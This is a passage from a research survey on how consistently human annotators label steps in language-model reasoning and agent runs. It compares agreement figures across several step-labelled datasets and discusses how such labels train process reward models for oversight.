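Disagreements over calculations and specialised knowledge are different, because some annotators could not tell whether the step was right. Jacovi and colleagues suggest recruiting people who know the subject. Calculations account for two in five of the undecided logical steps, and for these a calculator would often be enough. Disagreements of both kinds matter most for oversight, since a convention can't help a supervisor who doesn't understand the step.

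### Deciding in advance what counts as an error

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 on a task that looks similar. Annotators judged whether each step in a model's reasoning was faithful to a set of documents. The main difference is that the model received the documents before it answered, with instructions to use nothing else, so any claim the documents don't support is unfaithful, even if it is true.

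In one question, the model must find the main airport of the city where a footballer's team is based. The documents connect the player with the club IF Brommapojkarna, and the model states that the club is based in Bromma, a district of Stockholm. This is correct and leads to the right airport, but the documents don't mention it, so the step counts as unfaithful under GRACE's rule. In REVEAL, general knowledge was the most common reason annotators disagreed about factual steps. GRACE's rule leaves much less room for disagreement, but its labels then measure whether a model kept to its sources, which is narrower than whether it reasoned well.

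One of GRACE's main findings is that 49.5% of solutions with at least one unfaithful step reached the right answer. This figure is not comparable with the rates of trace errors in mathematics, because some unfaithful steps, like the one about Bromma, are true statements from an unapproved source. Others contain real mistakes, such as turning "almost all advances" in genetics into "every advance".

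Pham and colleagues also removed other sources of disagreement. They discarded more than half of the questions from two collections of logic problems, mostly because they called for hypothetical facts that the passage didn't contain. They trained the annotators on eight defined types of error, only four of which applied to any one question. Kappa for the type of error was 0.75. Two people labelled each solution and could reject it as unsuitable before they started. Pham and colleagues don't report how many solutions the annotators rejected.

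A list of error types probably helps people notice errors as well as name them. It helped models detect errors; when Pham and colleagues withheld the list from Gemma-4-31B, an open model, the model's score for detecting unfaithful steps fell from 77.5 to 68.8.

On the other hand, GRACE's test items were meant to be hard. Pham and colleagues chose 437 solutions on which three mid-sized open models had disagreed. This makes the high kappa more impressive, but only if people and those models find the same steps difficult. A person who has the passages on screen and knows what to look for can fairly easily find a sentence that a model might lose track of among many long passages.

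### One verdict for a whole solution

*Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement. For its dataset, CodeRQ-Bench, three experts judged GPT-4o's reasoning about short pieces of code, where the model had to either summarise a function or decide whether a program contained a bug. The experts' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.91 on the summary task and 0.95 on the bug task.

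The experts gave each multi-step solution a single verdict, correct or incorrect, on its reasoning as a whole, rather than labeling each step. Three experts who reject a solution because of three different steps therefore count as agreeing perfectly. The physicists who looked for first errors agreed far more often on whether a solution had an error than on where the first one was, so leaving out the location makes the task much easier.

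The experts also agreed on their own rules before they began, 13 for each task. For example, reasoning about a faulty program must acknowledge every bug that affects the program's visible behavior. When a disagreement exposed an ambiguity in the rules, they refined the rules and relabelled the affected solutions. They needed to discuss only 6 of the 139 summaries and 9 of the 252 bug reports. These counts are consistent with the published kappas, which suggests that the kappas measure agreement before discussion.

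CodeRQ-Bench also includes harder material. Its labels come from an earlier study, and these kappas don't cover them. In one case, a model plans in ten steps how to reset a Python program's logging system, which records what the program does. Each step sounds sensible, and an automatic evaluator gave them all full marks. But one step calls a function that the Python documentation reserves for when the program is about to close, and checking whether the steps follow from one another wouldn't reveal this mistake.

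Another case depends on a judgement about how cautious a model should be. The task is to set some unspecified options in the programming language R. The model picks a few common options and carries on. The label is "incorrect", because the model should have recognised that the instructions left the choice open. A different expert might well call those options reasonable defaults.

### Labels that annotators did not reach alone

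Agents are models that act by using tools, such as a search engine or a command line. In one respect, checking their steps matters more than checking a written argument, because an agent may send an email or delete a file before anyone objects. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 runs by five models on tasks that included web research and customer service. Two people with computer science degrees labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or incorrect. They agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767.

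A correct step must also advance the task. The neutral label is for reasonable attempts that achieve little, such as following a link that looks valid but turns out to be dead. It is incorrect to retry the same dead link without changing anything, or to accept a customer's claim without checking it when the agent has a tool to look it up.

In a pilot, annotators found the more complex runs ambiguous and agreed less. Fan and colleagues therefore gave them official solutions and labels from three language models, and told them to verify every step themselves. The final human labels matched those of each model only 67% to 72% of the time, which Fan and colleagues take as a sign of independent judgement. This rules out wholesale copying, but both annotators could still have followed the models on the steps they were unsure about, where copying would most raise the agreement between them.

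In a second, more useful check, a separate group relabelled 100 of the runs without seeing any model's labels, and 84.06% of their labels matched the originals. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models' labels probably made the work easier without introducing much bias. But disagreement rose by nearly half, from about 11% to 16%, even though two people had settled the original labels by discussion, which should make them easier to match than one person's first attempt. Unless the second group was less skilled, the models' labels probably account for some of the 89.1% agreement. Even so, 84% agreement without the models' help is fairly good for such varied tasks.

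Another rule makes the percentage harder to interpret. As in Hard2Verify, later steps that depend on a mistake are also marked incorrect, until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated. Two annotators who agree about an early error will therefore agree almost automatically about the steps that depend on it, and a disagreement can spread in the same way. The best model that Fan and colleagues tested as a judge matched 81.6% of the human step labels but correctly identified the first error, or the absence of any, in only 65.8% of runs. The paper reports no first-error figure for the annotators, but it is probably also lower than their 89% agreement on steps.

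In *LSR-Ben*, three annotators looked for the first error in each of several thousand solutions to science and logic problems. When they disagreed, each read the others' labels and reasons and either changed their mind or argued back, for up to two rounds. The dataset's 76.4% unanimity was measured after this process, and the paper does not report how often the three agreed at the start.

Even that figure is uncertain. Unanimity ranges from 72.0% on mixed logic problems to 92.1% on inductive ones and averages about 81% across the nine fields. Since the fields are almost equal in size, either the total or some of the field figures must be wrong. The researchers also discarded about 15% of the solutions, including those on which all three annotators still differed after both rounds, so the annotators probably ended up unanimous on about two thirds of all the solutions they labelled.

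Annotators took about ten minutes per solution. Solutions average 13.7 steps, so each step got less than a minute, compared with five to ten minutes in REVEAL. Annotators who found an early error did not have to judge the steps after it, but this explains at most a small part of the difference.

### Naming the kind of step, or the mistake that mattered

People also differ when they only have to describe a step. In *MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), two doctoral students labelled 775 steps by the kind of thinking they contained. They gave each step one or two of 15 labels, such as retrieving a fact, comparing, backtracking and checking one's own work. The students chose exactly the same labels for 51.3% of the steps. Agreement rises to 83.4% if it also counts steps where one student chose a single label and the other chose that label plus a second.

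The looser measure is easy to satisfy here because one student tended to give a single label, which counts as a match if it is either of the two labels the other student chose. The published kappa for this measure, 0.832, is almost the same as the raw percentage because it is corrected for only about 1% chance agreement. Chance agreement must be higher than that, since retrieval alone makes up a quarter of the labels in the training data.

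Wang and colleagues use the labels to estimate how often one kind of step follows another, so they don't need every label to be right. Differences over individual steps partly cancel out in such averages. When they compared estimates based on different models' labels, the probabilities differed by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points on average. They call this small, but with 15 kinds of step, the average probability is only about 7%. The labels may be good enough for these estimates and still give a supervisor little information about any particular step.

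When a multi-agent system fails at a task, its developer wants to know which mistake to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) presents Who&When, a dataset built from the logs of 127 such systems. Each of its 184 annotations identifies the agent responsible for a failure and the step with the decisive error, and explains in plain language what went wrong.

Labeling the decisive error is harder than labeling the first error, since the first error may have done no harm. Even in the successful runs in AgentProcessBench, 4% to 14% of steps were incorrect, depending on the type of task. The annotator has to imagine how the run would have continued without each mistake, because the log only records the run with all of them.

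A failed run may not always have a decisive error. Fan and colleagues argue that agents fail through an accumulation of small mistakes rather than a single one. If that is right, two careful people could reasonably blame different steps. Their evidence is that failed runs contain far more incorrect steps than successful ones, between 32% and 65%. However, their labelling rule would produce the same pattern from a single early mistake, because it marks every step that depends on the mistake as incorrect. To settle this, someone would have to correct one step and let the agent continue from there.

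### Comparing the figures

| Dataset | Task | Label | Annotators per item | Agreement measure | Value | Share discarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REVEAL | General-knowledge questions | Support from a paragraph | 5 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.49 | 18% of answers set aside |
| REVEAL | General-knowledge questions | Correct or incorrect inference | 5 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.46 | the same 18% |
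| GRACE | Questions about supplied documents | Faithful or unfaithful step | 2 | Cohen's kappa | 0.82 | not reported |
| GRACE | Questions about supplied documents | Type of error | 2 | Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | not reported |
| AgentProcessBench | Tasks for agents with tools | Correct, neutral or incorrect step | 2 | Percentage; Cohen's kappa | 89.1%; 0.767 | none reported |
| CodeRQ-Bench | Summarising code | Correct or incorrect solution | 3 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.91 | none reported |
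| CodeRQ-Bench | Finding bugs | Correct or incorrect solution | 3 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.95 | none reported |
| LSR-Ben | Science and logic problems | First error | 3 | Unanimous after discussion | 76.4% | about 15% |
| MR-ALIGN | Factual questions | Kind of step | 2 | Exact match; looser match | 51.3%; 83.4% | none reported |

The figures in this table can't establish that reasoning about code is the easiest to judge and reasoning about general knowledge the hardest, even though sorting by value gives that order. They would change a great deal if the same people had reported the same judgements differently. For example, runs in AgentProcessBench have 8.5 steps on average. If disagreements fell on steps at random, annotators who agree on 89.1% of steps would agree on every step of a typical run only about 37% of the time. Disagreements cluster, so the true share is higher, but it is still well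 below 89%.

For the datasets with two possible labels, a fairer comparison is how often a second annotator confirms a first one's objection. Calculated as for REVEAL, this rate is about 90% for GRACE, 93% for CodeRQ-Bench's summaries and 97% for its bugs, compared with roughly half for REVEAL's inferences, so the gap is not just a product of the statistics. But REVEAL's annotators had to locate the faulty inference in an answer on almost any subject, while CodeRQ-Bench's annotators followed rules they had written themselves and could reject a solution without saying where it went wrong.

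To separate the effect of the subject from that of the procedure, researchers would need comparable annotators to label the same solutions under different procedures. In these datasets, only the 100 relabelled runs in AgentProcessBench come close to such a test.

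## Where annotators disagree about the right decomposition

Two people can divide the same problem differently and both be right, so low agreement on decompositions is weaker evidence of error than low agreement on whether a sum is correct. Much of the disagreement that simple measures count is harmless. The differences that matter most for oversight are about strategy and which steps depend on which.

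The disagreements fall into six main kinds:

| What they disagree about | One annotator | Another annotator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How finely to cut | Find flights from Atlanta to Baltimore | Find flights, keep those from Atlanta, then keep those to Baltimore |
| Where one step ends | A sentence and the equation it introduces are one step | They are two steps |
| Order | Filter by day, then by airline | Filter by airline, then by day |
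| Strategy | Add up the bookings to get the cost of a trip | Compare the bank balance before and after |
| How much a step must spell out | "Swirl gently" is a complete instruction | It needs a speed and a duration |
| Valid steps that build on an error | Correct, because the step follows | Wrong, because it starts from a wrong number |

### One request, two decompositions

Wolfson and colleagues illustrate several of these differences with a request for all flights from Atlanta to Baltimore, on any airline, on Thursday:

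| Step | Five-step version | Three-step version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Return flights | Return flights from Atlanta to Baltimore |
| 2 | Return #1 from Atlanta | Return #1 on any airline |
| 3 | Return #2 to Baltimore | Return #2 on Thursday |
| 4 | Return #3 on Thursday | |
| 5 | Return #4 from any airline | |

By BREAK's standard rules the three-step version is not fully decomposed, but both versions return the right flights. Each filter is an intersection of sets. Write F for all flights, A for those from Atlanta, B for those to Baltimore, T for those on Thursday and L for those on any airline. The two versions are then:

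- Five steps: (((F ∩ A) ∩ B) ∩ T) ∩ L
- Three steps: ((F ∩ A ∩ B) ∩ L) ∩ T

Intersecting sets gives the same result in any order or grouping. Every flight is on some airline, so L excludes nothing, and an annotator could drop that step without changing the answer.

Exact match, the strictest way to compare decompositions, gives 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. Wolfson and colleagues found 54 correct decompositions among 100 produced by their model, but only 16 of the 54 matched the human version exactly. Among the coarser, high-level decompositions, 4 of the 27 correct ones matched exactly.

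Graph edit distance is less strict. It finds the set of edits with the smallest total weight that turns one decomposition's graph of steps and arrows into the other's. Adding or removing a step or an arrow has a weight of 1. Rewording a step has a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how many words the two versions share. Dividing the total by the size of the larger graph gives the final score, where 0 means the graphs are identical.

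The five-step version has four arrows and the three-step version has two, so any conversion must remove at least two steps and two arrows, which takes 4 edits. One way is to delete the first two steps with their arrows and reword the other three steps, which adds at most 3 edits, so the total is between 4 and 7. If size means steps plus arrows, the larger graph has a size of 9, and dividing by that gives a distance between 0.44 and 0.78.

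Barely half of the model's decompositions that Wolfson and colleagues read were correct, yet the model's average distance from the human decompositions was only 0.32. A careful person who wrote the three-step version would have scored worse than the model on this measure.

The measure can also pair the wrong steps. Matching every step by meaning would give a score of at least 8, because the Thursday and airline steps come in the opposite order and none of the arrows would be kept. The lowest-scoring conversion must therefore count some step as a rewording of an unrelated one, for example "to Baltimore" as a rewording of "on any airline". Wolfson and colleagues also tried a variant that can merge and split steps, which handles the difference in granularity but not in order. It was so slow that they used it only on graphs of up to five steps.

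In 2021, Hasson and Berant compared decompositions by their logical form instead. They translated each step into a formal operation with its inputs, rewrote both decompositions in a standard form, and checked whether they matched. If the standard form splits merged filters and sorts them, the two flight decompositions differ only in whether they use "on" or "from". But somebody has to decide which rewrites are safe, and no short list of rules will cover every equivalence. For example, a program would need a special rule to recognise that BREAK's two ways of counting the objects other than cylinders are equivalent.

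Running both decompositions on the same data would be a more direct test, but a match on one database could be a coincidence. For example, a decomposition that doesn't filter by day would still match if the airline flew only on Thursdays.

### How finely to cut

The best size for a step depends on who has to carry it out. Binder, Mattar and colleagues studied this with virtual block towers in *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs* (2025). Participants had to rebuild a tower from a few types of block and couldn't move a block once they had placed it. The researchers' model gives each subgoal *g*, a part of the tower to build next, a utility:

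U(g) = P(g) − λC(g)

P is the share of the tower that the subgoal completes. C is the effort of working out how to build it, which the researchers estimated by counting the arrangements a search program had to consider. The weight λ measures how strongly the planner avoids that effort.

In simulations, a higher λ generally led to easier subgoals. At the extreme, these were often smaller too, so the planner needed more of them. Two people who want to build the same tower could therefore divide the work differently just because one finds planning more effortful. The researchers did not estimate λ for each person, but the model's planning costs do resemble human ones. Across 190 subgoals, its cost estimates correlated at 0.56 with the time people took to plan. When participants chose between subgoals that made equal progress, their choices also reflected the difference in cost.

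Human-factors specialists have faced the same problem since the 1960s. Their method, hierarchical task analysis, breaks a job such as running a chemical plant into goals and subgoals. Under an early stopping rule, analysts multiply the probability of failure at a step by the cost of that failure, and divide the step further only if the product is too high. This seems like a good rule for oversight too, because it adds detail where a mistake is likely or costly. But two analysts who estimate the risks differently will still stop at different depths.

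### Where one step ends

A model's written reasoning doesn't come with agreed boundaries between steps. In *TRACES* (2026), Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues list four ways in which researchers divide it:

- by token or sentence
- by paragraph, usually at blank lines
- by having the model write a special marker between steps
- by having a model divide the finished text

They found no consensus on what a step is and chose blank lines because most recent work does.

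Blank lines often put the breaks between steps in awkward places. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model's solution to a problem about complex numbers. The words "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" form one step, which an annotator can hardly call right or wrong, and the equation they introduce forms the next.

Xiong and colleagues wrote three rules for dividing a solution into steps. A step should have a single purpose, its lines should form one continuous piece of reasoning, and a new step should begin when the solution enters a new phase, such as moving from solving an equation to checking the answer. They had a larger model divide solutions by these rules, then trained two small models on the results to mark their own steps while writing solutions. The average number of steps fell from 9.6 to 6.0 for one model and from 9.9 to 6.8 for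 the other. Accuracy hardly changed, and the solutions got slightly longer.

The same reasoning can therefore be divided into a third fewer steps, which changes any statistic that counts steps. If every flawed solution has one wrong step, about 10% of the steps in flawed solutions are wrong at 9.6 steps per solution and about 17% at 6.0, even though the model makes no more mistakes. Agreement changes too, as with ProcessBench's reformatted solutions, because two annotators are more likely to mark the same step as wrong when steps are long than when each is a single line.

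The problem is worse with newer models, which write longer reasoning. Belkhiter and colleagues counted the steps, separated by blank lines, that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote. It averaged 14 steps on GSM8K, 95 on MATH and 469 on AIME, a harder competition. At the five to ten minutes per step that REVEAL's annotators took, an average AIME solution would take one person 39 to 78 hours. Many of these steps would take less time because they are short, averaging 28 tokens (word fragments), but even at a minute each, the solution would take nearly eight hours.

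For some purposes, the exact boundaries between steps don't matter much. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted the paragraphs of models' reasoning into 17 kinds of thinking, such as deduction, making a plan, or checking earlier work. Of these paragraphs, 82.2% contained exactly one kind. When they divided 100 solutions by sentence instead, they got about 63% more units, but the main patterns stayed broadly the same.

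That is reassuring about averages, but much less so about individual labels. If one sentence in a three-sentence paragraph is false, labeling the paragraph as a single step gives one wrong step, while splitting it by sentence gives one wrong step and two that may be correct. An overseer who wants to know which claim to reject needs the split by sentence, or at least a note identifying the false sentence.

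### Order, and which steps depend on which

The order of two steps matters only if swapping them changes the result. Filtering flights by day and by airline gives the same list in either order. But someone who wants the cheapest flight on Thursday has to pick out Thursday's flights before looking for the cheapest. If they first find the cheapest flight of the week and then check the day, they will probably end up with nothing.

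To tell these cases apart, annotators need to know what each step takes from earlier ones. *Process-Level Representation of Scientific Protocols with Interactive Annotation* (Tamari, Bai and colleagues, 2021) measured how well people agree about this. Four computer science undergraduates created its dataset, X-WLP, by turning 279 biochemistry protocols into graphs of laboratory operations and the objects they act on. They worked in a text-based game that simulated a laboratory, typing commands to pick up a vial and chill it, for example. The game tracked each container's contents and the order of operations, and warned the annotator if an operation lacked something to act on.

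Two people annotated each of 44 protocols. Their agreement, as an F1 score out of 100, was:

| What the annotators had to identify | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Objects, quantities and other details | 89.7 |
| Operations, such as mixing or chilling | 86.7 |
| The whole graph | 85.0 |
| The main objects that each operation acts on | 80.5 |
| Links to objects that take part in several operations | 73.1 |

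The annotators agreed fairly well on what the steps were but less well on what passed between them. Tamari and colleagues think the links in the last row were hardest because they usually span several sentences. One protocol introduces a vial in its first sentence and then mostly stops mentioning it, although every later operation uses it. The last sentence calls it the "ligation mixture", after what it now contains.

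Agreement would probably have been lower than these figures if the annotators had worked from scratch. They started from an earlier dataset in which other people had already marked the objects, operations and links within each sentence. Those marks helped most with the parts where agreement was highest. But biochemists might have agreed more than computer science students.

The missing links matter more for oversight than the order of two filters, because there is usually a right answer about whether a link exists. For example, the vial in the fifth sentence either is or isn't the vial in the first. A reviewer also needs the links to know which later steps to distrust if an earlier one is wrong.

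### Which strategy to follow

When people choose their own intermediate goals, their choices overlap a good deal but not completely. Correa, Ho and colleagues tested this with 806 people in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2023). Each participant learned to navigate one of 30 networks of eight locations, with 21 to 30 people assigned to each network. The researchers then gave them ten trips to plan and asked, in two different ways, about a stop along the route.

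When the question used the word "subgoal", an individual's choices had an average correlation of 0.71 with the group's choices for that network, which means that the group's choices account for about half of the variation in one person's. The correlation was 0.63 when the question asked only for a location that participants would visit along the way. It was 0.37 for a third question, about which location they would pick for instant teleportation, but participants answered this only once, so chance affected the result more.

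The two questions about trips gave almost identical results when averaged over everyone, with a correlation of 0.98, so the group's preferences were very stable even though individuals differed. People tended to choose busy junctions. The best predictor of the group's preferences was betweenness centrality, which is how often a location lies on the shortest routes between other places. StrategyQA's questions usually depend on one idea, and they may produce high agreement for a similar reason.

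A later experiment recorded whole plans. In *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation* (2025), Correa, Sanborn and colleagues had people write programs that guide a robot around a grid to switch on lights. Participants could group instructions into a subroutine and reuse it. The analysis covers 171 people, most without programming experience, who each worked on the same ten puzzles.

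People often wrote different subroutines to make the robot move the same way. In one puzzle, a useful series of moves occurs three times, twice just after a left turn. Most people made a subroutine of the moves alone and wrote the turns separately. A few made a second subroutine that included the turn. Both programs are equally long and make the robot do the same thing. Participants generally liked to reuse one subroutine many times, sometimes even when a shorter program would have earned them a larger bonus.

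Much of the variation was superficial, as in BREAK. Before their analysis, the researchers removed instructions that had no effect, put the subroutines in a standard order and made a few similar changes. This altered 52% of the programs and raised the share that matched one of a large set of computer-generated solutions from 41% to 78%. The remaining programs were not necessarily bad, since the generated set covered only fairly short solutions.

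People wrote more varied programs for harder puzzles. If this is true of other tasks, agreement on short factual questions will overstate agreement on the difficult work that scalable oversight is meant for. People who wrote one of the common programs also finished faster and needed fewer test runs. Common decompositions may be easier to think through, and perhaps easier to check, although no one in the experiment checked another person's program.

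Some strategies are worse than others, and this can be hard to see one step at a time. Binder and colleagues simulated a planner that always picked the best next subgoal without considering later ones. On 68% of the towers, it chose a part that it could build but that made the rest impossible. A planner that looked one subgoal further ahead got stuck on 17%. Someone reviewing the shortsighted planner's choices individually would have found that each was achievable and made good progress, and would have approved plans that were impossible to finish.

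### How much a step has to spell out

A person with laboratory experience can follow the instruction "swirl gently", but a robot needs a speed and a duration. Tamari and colleagues let annotators record "gently" as written and left each laboratory to translate it for its own equipment. An annotator writing for the robot would have had to call the instruction incomplete.

Experts leave out a lot when they describe their work. In the earlier annotations that X-WLP builds on, which linked words only within a sentence, 19% of operations had no main object, so the reader had to work out from context what to chill or shake. People who interview experts about their jobs often find that they also skip whole steps, having done them so many times that they no longer notice them. A second expert may miss the same steps, and the two would then agree on an incomplete list.

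General knowledge was the most common reason for disagreement about facts in REVEAL, and it raises the same issue of what a reader can fill in. EntailmentBank dealt with this by specifying a young child as the reader. In oversight, the reader is the overseer, who may know much less about the subject than the model does. A step that satisfies a specialist may be too brief for the person who has to approve it. If specialists accept a step and other annotators ask for more, their disagreement shows who can check it, and a majority vote would discard that information.

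### Valid steps that build on an error

Suppose a search agent misreads a page, picks the wrong author for a book, and then correctly looks up where that person was born. Under Hard2Verify's rule, the lookup counts as wrong because it depends on the earlier mistake. ProcessBench would leave it unlabelled. Another annotator might reasonably mark it correct, because the agent did find that person's birthplace.

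These annotators don't disagree about what happened. They are answering different questions, one about whether the step is valid in itself and one about whether its result is safe to use. Annotators could record the answer to the first question and let a program work out the second:

sound(i) = valid(i) and sound(j) for every earlier step j that step i uses

Each annotator would judge only whether a step is valid and which earlier steps it uses. Anyone who preferred a different convention could then recalculate the labels without paying for new annotations. The list of earlier steps is the weak point, because X-WLP's annotators agreed least on links of this kind.

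Another solution is to mark only the mistake that established the failure. For *SearchAuditor* (2026), Liang, Liu and colleagues collected 1,243 failed web searches by AI agents, with an average of 73 messages each. Annotators marked the earliest decision that established the failure, where a correction would have made the right answer reachable again, and ignored later symptoms. When a search returned misleading material, they marked the decision to run that search if it was a mistake, and otherwise the first decision that misused the material.

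Even with these rules, the exact step can be ambiguous, so the annotators also marked a tolerance span, the shortest stretch of consecutive messages that contains every acceptable answer. With GPT-5.5 as the underlying model, the researchers' auditing system found the exact step in 44.9% of runs and a step within the span in 58.7%, so about a quarter of the answers that missed the exact step still fell within the span.

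The spans are a sensible addition, but each span records only one annotator's uncertainty and doesn't measure how far people differ. A single person labelled each run, after a language model had suggested where to look. To find out whether the spans are wide enough, two people would have to mark the same runs independently and see how often each one's critical step falls inside the other's span.

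### Noise to remove or information to keep

Most creators of step-labelled data treat disagreement as noise. They tighten the instructions, take a majority vote, or discard items that annotators can't agree on. In a 2022 paper on what she calls human label variation, Barbara Plank argued against doing this by default. People often label things differently because the material is ambiguous or several answers are plausible, and a single gold label hides this from anyone who trains or tests a model on the data. REVEAL's creators preserved some of this variation by releasing all five sets of labels for their borderline cases.

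Both views are right about some kinds of disagreement. Tighter rules work well for step boundaries, the order of interchangeable steps, and valid steps that build on an error. Any clear convention will do in these cases, but when annotators follow different ones, the resulting differences make the more interesting disagreements harder to see. Tighter rules also work for most disagreements about granularity, except when someone asks for smaller steps because they can't judge the large one.

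Differences in strategy are worth keeping. Correa and colleagues had more than 20 people per network, so they could tell which subgoals were popular and which were rare. With only one decomposition per question, researchers can't tell this, and an overseer has no second way to check the answer. Differences in how much annotators spell out are also worth keeping, at least if the dataset records what each annotator knew about the subject.

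Better tools, such as X-WLP's simulator, help with disagreements about which steps depend on which, as does having another annotator look at the disputed link. A stricter rule won't help an annotator who has lost track of a vial, and keeping both answers usually means keeping a mistake.

Asking annotators to label some items twice would help separate careless slips from stable differences. Belkhiter and colleagues did this with four language models, having each sort the same 1,000 reasoning steps by type five times. Each model's agreement with itself, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. They then compared the models using each model's most consistent label for each step, which should have removed many of the random slips, but Cohen's kappa was still only 0.38 to 0.60. The models must therefore have applied the categories somewhat differently.

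Researchers could test whether disagreement is noise by having annotators label the same items twice. If annotators contradict their own earlier labels about as often as they contradict each other, the disagreement is mostly noise, and averaging over more annotators will reduce it. If they repeat their own labels but differ from one another, adding annotators won't remove the disagreement. Researchers could then show each annotator the other's decomposition and ask whether it is acceptable. If both say yes, both decompositions are right and should be in the dataset.

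## Training verifiers on human and machine-made step labels

A verifier learns the mistakes and conventions in its labels as well as the correct judgments, so disagreements among annotators carry over into training. The first strong step-by-step verifiers in mathematics were trained on human labels, and such verifiers still find errors better than those trained on the simplest machine-made labels. Verifiers trained on filtered and formally checked labels have since done better on most tests, but few comparisons separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the solutions being labeled.

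### From step labels to a solution score

A process reward model is usually a language model that has learned one extra task. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to read a solution and predict, after the last token of each step, the label that a person had given that step. If y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, and p is the model's estimate of the probability that the step is correct, training of this kind reduces:

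loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For a step labelled correct, the loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. Confident disagreement with a label produces a high loss even if the label is wrong, so a mislabelled step affects training most when the model would otherwise have judged the step correctly.

To choose among several solutions to a problem, developers need one score for each. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores:

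score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying the step scores gives the probability that every step is correct, provided that each score is the probability that its step is correct given that the earlier steps are. OpenAI's labels fit that reading because labellers stopped at the first error. DeepMind's don't quite fit, since each label covers all the steps so far, and the last score alone should give the probability that every step is correct.

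Lightman and colleagues also tried taking the lowest step score, but the product worked best. However, the product penalises length. Five steps at 0.95 each give 0.77, while twenty steps at 0.98 each give 0.67, so the shorter solution ranks higher even though the verifier scores each of its steps lower. Taking the lowest score would rank the longer solution higher.

The effect of label noise grows with solution length in the same way. If a labeller or verifier wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, independently, and one flag is enough to reject a solution, about a third of correct 20-step solutions are rejected. The version of DeepSeek-R1 that Belkhiter and colleagues tested averaged 95 steps on MATH problems, and at that length 85% would be rejected. To keep rejections to 5%, the verifier could wrongly flag no more than about one correct step in 1,850. In practice, wrong flags cluster, which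 lowers these rejection rates, and a verifier used only to rank solutions can still work with some noise if it affects all of them about equally.

Multiplying also treats every error as final, although current models often notice a mistake and fix it. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, object that PRM800K has no labels for what happens after the first error. Their verifier estimates two probabilities at each step: *a*, that the step breaks reasoning that was sound, and *b*, that it repairs reasoning that was not. The probability that the reasoning is sound after step *t* is then:

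pₜ = pₜ₋₁(1 − aₜ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁)bₜ

With *a* at 0.02 and *b* at zero, this gives the same 67% after twenty steps. If *b* is 0.3 instead, the result levels off at about 94% as the solution gets longer.

This design also needs fewer human labels. Gan and colleagues used only a fifth of PRM800K and added three solutions labelled by outcome for every one with step labels. They report that their verifier outperformed an established one from Alibaba's Qwen team by an average of 5.6% when guiding a search and 2.1% when supplying rewards for training. The risk is that, under outcome labels, any error before a right answer counts as corrected, even if a second error merely cancelled it out. To make such cases rarer, Gan and colleagues used outcome data that a model had already filtered.

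### The first comparisons

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision, using a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The model generated 96 solutions to each test problem, and either a majority vote or a verifier picked one.

| How the model learned | What picked the solution | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
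| Rewards for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for right answers | Verifier trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Verifier trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Verifier trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two rows are the basis for the paper's best-known finding, that the two kinds of supervision lead to similar answers but very different reasoning. The raters disagreed a lot about which solutions were flawed, but the model rewarded for right answers looks worse by either count (7.9% against 4.8% if both raters had to flag a solution, and 31.7% against 18.0% if one was enough). In one solution, it correctly calculates that Tyrion uses six face masks a day, then states that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubles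 six to get the right answer for two days.

Process supervision in that comparison meant imitating solutions that people had written. Only the last two rows show what step labels add, and they differ by just roughly two solutions (4.4% against 3.5%, with about 200 rated solutions per model). The outcome-trained verifier had also trained on 96 solutions to each training problem, while the step-trained verifier started as a copy of it and then trained on only 1,560 more solutions, with human labels.

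The outcome-trained verifier did so well because it had more or less learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time but the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the final answer. They warn that this may not hold in fields where a bad process can produce a good outcome, since bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer in mathematics.

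The verifiers also helped the system decide when not to answer. When it declined the 30% of questions on which the step-trained verifier was least confident, the share of wrong answers fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

A year later, Lightman and colleagues found that step labels had a clear advantage on harder problems. A model based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and the verifier trained on PRM800K picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. It beat both an outcome-trained verifier and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. When choosing among 100 solutions to each question from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained verifier and 61.3% for voting.

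That comparison wasn't controlled, since the outcome-trained verifier learned from different solutions, and about ten times as many. A fair test with human labels would have been very expensive, so Lightman and colleagues used their best verifier, a large model, to label solutions instead. They trained small verifiers on identical solutions with three kinds of label: the large verifier's judgement of each step, its judgement of the whole solution, and an automatic check of the final answer. The verifiers trained on step labels did best at every amount of data, and those trained on the final-answer check did worst.

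This is good evidence that knowing where a solution goes wrong helps a verifier learn. It is weaker evidence for human labels in particular, because a single model applies a more consistent standard than dozens of people do. The experiment also showed that a model's labels were good enough to train other models, and many researchers have since built on this result.

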